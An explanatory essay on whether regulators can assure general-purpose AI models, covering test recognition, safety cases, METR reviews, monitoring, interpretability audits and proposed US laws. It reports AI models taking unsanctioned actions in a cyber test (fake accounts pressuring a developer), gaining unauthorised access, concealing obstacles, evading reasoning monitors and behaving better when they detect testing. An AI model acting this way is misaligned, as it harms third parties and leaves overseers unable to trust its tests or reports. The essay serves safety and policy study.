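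A judge's written reasons commit the court to a justification, even if they don't describe how she actually reached her decision. If the justification is bad, an appeal court can overturn the decision. A saliency map or a list of factors creates such a commitment only if the institution has to stand by it. The law could require lenders to stand by the reasons they give. If a bank gave length of residence as its reason for refusing a loan, and the applicant proved that the bank had recorded the wrong moving date, the bank would have to run the model again with the right one. If the result was still a refusal, the bank would have to give her another reason.

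## Can general-purpose AI models be assured in this way?

Regulators have accepted products whose workings were unexplained, based on their track record, when those products did one job in known conditions. General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fit that description poorly. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and discuss a diagnosis, and companies increasingly run these models as agents that carry out long tasks by operating a computer.

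### What a general-purpose model lacks

A runway detector fails when it misplaces a corner by more than the permitted margin. But "fewer than one failure in 1,000" has no clear meaning for Claude, because each task has its own standard of failure and the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. A regulator can avoid this problem by approving one use at a time. If a hospital wanted a model only to sort referral letters, it could test the model on 2,995 letters and apply the usual formula. That approval would not, however, cover the risk that most worries safety researchers, that a capable agent will do something harmful that nobody asked for.

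An agent's operational design domain is also hard to enforce. The runway detector can only output eight numbers, whereas an agent can act on whatever its computer can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because the test was a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, the 21 per cent rate is almost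 no guide to how the model behaves when it summarises contracts.

Failures in AI models and their safeguards can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, using a first filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk report, notes an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that Anthropic had not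 noticed earlier.

Developers freeze a model's weights before release, but they soon replace the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions, so an approval would have to specify the instructions too. Some harm occurs before there is a final version to approve. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack became public in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

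### When the model can recognise a test

Regulators have dealt before with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The cars met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

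Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the switch that changed how its cars ran during emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the software. A language model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and nobody can detect this by inspecting the model's weights. This is worse than ordinary distribution shift. Fog on a coastal road may change how a self-driving car behaves, but the fog doesn't depend on whether engineers are testing the car. With the language model, the difference between testing and use itself changes the behaviour.

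A little algebra shows how much the evidence weakens. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of real cases. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and treats any test it doesn't recognise like real use. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, the failure rate in testing is (1 − r) × m. A run of 2,995 tests without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that this product is below 0.001. The regulator wants to know m, and can conclude only that:

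m < 0.001 / (1 − r)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100%, so no limit at all |

More tests would lower these limits if the regulator knew r, but she doesn't. No number of tests is enough if the model detects every one.

Evaluators estimate r by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The count gives only a minimum for r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned possible testing much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".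 Alignment here means that a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend.

One of OpenAI's own tests has the same weakness. The company put a forbidden shortcut in some difficult hacking problems. Sol tried to use it in most runs and Astra never did, but Astra's reasoning often dealt with how the test would be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, now states that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

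The newest results are for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model had detected that it was in a test. In some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The fall in improper actions could reflect better behaviour, better detection of simulated workplaces, or both.

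The British incident was ambiguous in the same way. XenoSpectrum reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

A regulator could follow the West Virginia researchers and measure real use. If reviewers choose conversations at random after they have ended, the model cannot predict which ones they will read, and the ordinary formula applies again. But the reviewers have to recognise harmful actions, users have to accept that strangers may read their conversations, and the evidence is available only once the model is in service. That may be acceptable for bad advice about contracts, but much less so for an agent that could break into a hospital's computers.

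### The safety case for a frontier model

Because no single test result is enough, developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) have begun to write assurance cases, which they usually call safety cases or risk reports. There are three main arguments: the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, or the model is disposed to behave safely. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out these arguments in 2024, along with a fourth that relies on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

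Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three in its section on misalignment. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear in most settings, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some.

| Argument | Anthropic's main claims | What could undermine them |
|---|---|---|
| Not capable enough | The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Abilities that tests missed, or a sudden jump in larger models |
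| Disposed to behave safely | Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low | Models that recognise tests, or harmful contexts that nobody tried |
| Safeguards hold | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment | Activity that the monitors don't cover or misjudge |

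Anthropic lists the weaknesses in the first two rows among the limitations of its case. The claim about pervasive misalignment rests on four grounds: experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the company trained these particular models, and an alignment assessment of the finished ones. These grounds are not independent. If Claude models can recognise tests, that weakens both the alignment assessment and any evidence about earlier models that came from similar tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which falls short of the independent checking that an aviation authority would expect.

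### What METR concluded

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

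In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR's best guess was that this rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

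A reviewer can accept a conclusion as a best guess but find the evidence offered for it inadequate for assurance. A surveyor may think a bridge is probably sound because it carries only light traffic, and still refuse to certify it because the inspection report is poor. METR's guess also depended on the argument that will stop being valid soonest, which is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. That assessment has to be redone for each stronger model, and the tests are becoming too easy to show what models cannot do. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged from trends and other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's best tests of this kind also no longer distinguish between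 models, because the models score too well.

METR has reached similar verdicts on other parts of Anthropic's case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey that counted missing answers as "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Test recognition was also METR's main disagreement in its March review (2026) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

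The argument from safeguards should be the strongest, but it is harder to make for general-purpose models than for a drone. The monitor that protects a drone from the network that flies it is a short program that compares two distances. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. Nobody can verify such a monitor by conventional methods, and the institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

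A more ordinary problem is incomplete monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error). The company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. These are improvements, but a model that recognises tests could pass this evaluation too.

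### Could interpretability fill the gap?

If a model's behaviour in tests is poor evidence, its internal computation might be better evidence. Even if a model's answers conceal its aims, it may still have to represent them internally. This is the most attractive argument for using interpretability in safety cases, and researchers have tried examining models' internals in several published audits.

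In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give answers it predicted an automated grader would score highly, even when users would not like them. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. One of the successful techniques was the sparse autoencoder, which is used to look for patterns in a model's internal activity. But searching the training data also helped, so the result supports giving auditors access to weights and training data more clearly than it supports relying on interpretability alone. The researchers also knew there was a hidden objective because they had planted it, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't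 tell whether the model has no problem or the audit missed it.

Another audit, carried out before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, dealt with test recognition directly. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressed them to try to reduce r in the formula, and reran some of the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Such an increase is strong evidence that the original scores were too good, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because the researchers may have suppressed only some of the patterns involved.

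In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that researchers will eventually be able to scan a model much as doctors scan a brain, and find tendencies to lie or seek power that its behaviour does not reveal. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that current methods are too error-prone and incomplete to show that a model has no hidden aims, and that behavioural tests can't show this either. He would use interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

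Nanda has the stronger argument so far. The audits found faults, but a safety case needs to rule them out, and METR still judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate in October 2026, after more than a year of further work. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because interpretability can be useful without explaining a whole model. If it could reliably show whether a model had recognised a test, evaluators could discard the tests the model recognised and count the rest, which would restore some of sampling's value as evidence.

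### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff now have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that banking supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

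Redactions can still remove most of the important evidence from a published assessment. METR also assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relied on the redacted evidence.

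OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the company's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

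| Assessor | Subject | What it can see | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data, monitoring systems | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Covers one run in the first phase |
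| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, safety case documents | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes of the assessments are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships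 with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that verification is the right aim yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In engineering terms, there is no agreed requirement to verify against. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Publication would conflict with the companies' wish to keep research secrets. A public regulator could ease this conflict by examining the research in confidence, as aviation authorities do with manufacturers' designs, but it would need the power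 to demand access.

### What a US regulator could demand

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating AI by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

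Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats this draft as a reworked FRONTIER Act, tougher on some points and more lenient on others, and objects that it would have displaced much state law.

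Regulators approve medicines and aircraft before release, but approval at that point would come too late to prevent a failure like the Hugging Face attack, which began during development. Evaluators inside the company could examine a model during development, but they would still need a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. According to METR's account of the August report, a developer can be right that the risk is low without having good enough evidence to show it.
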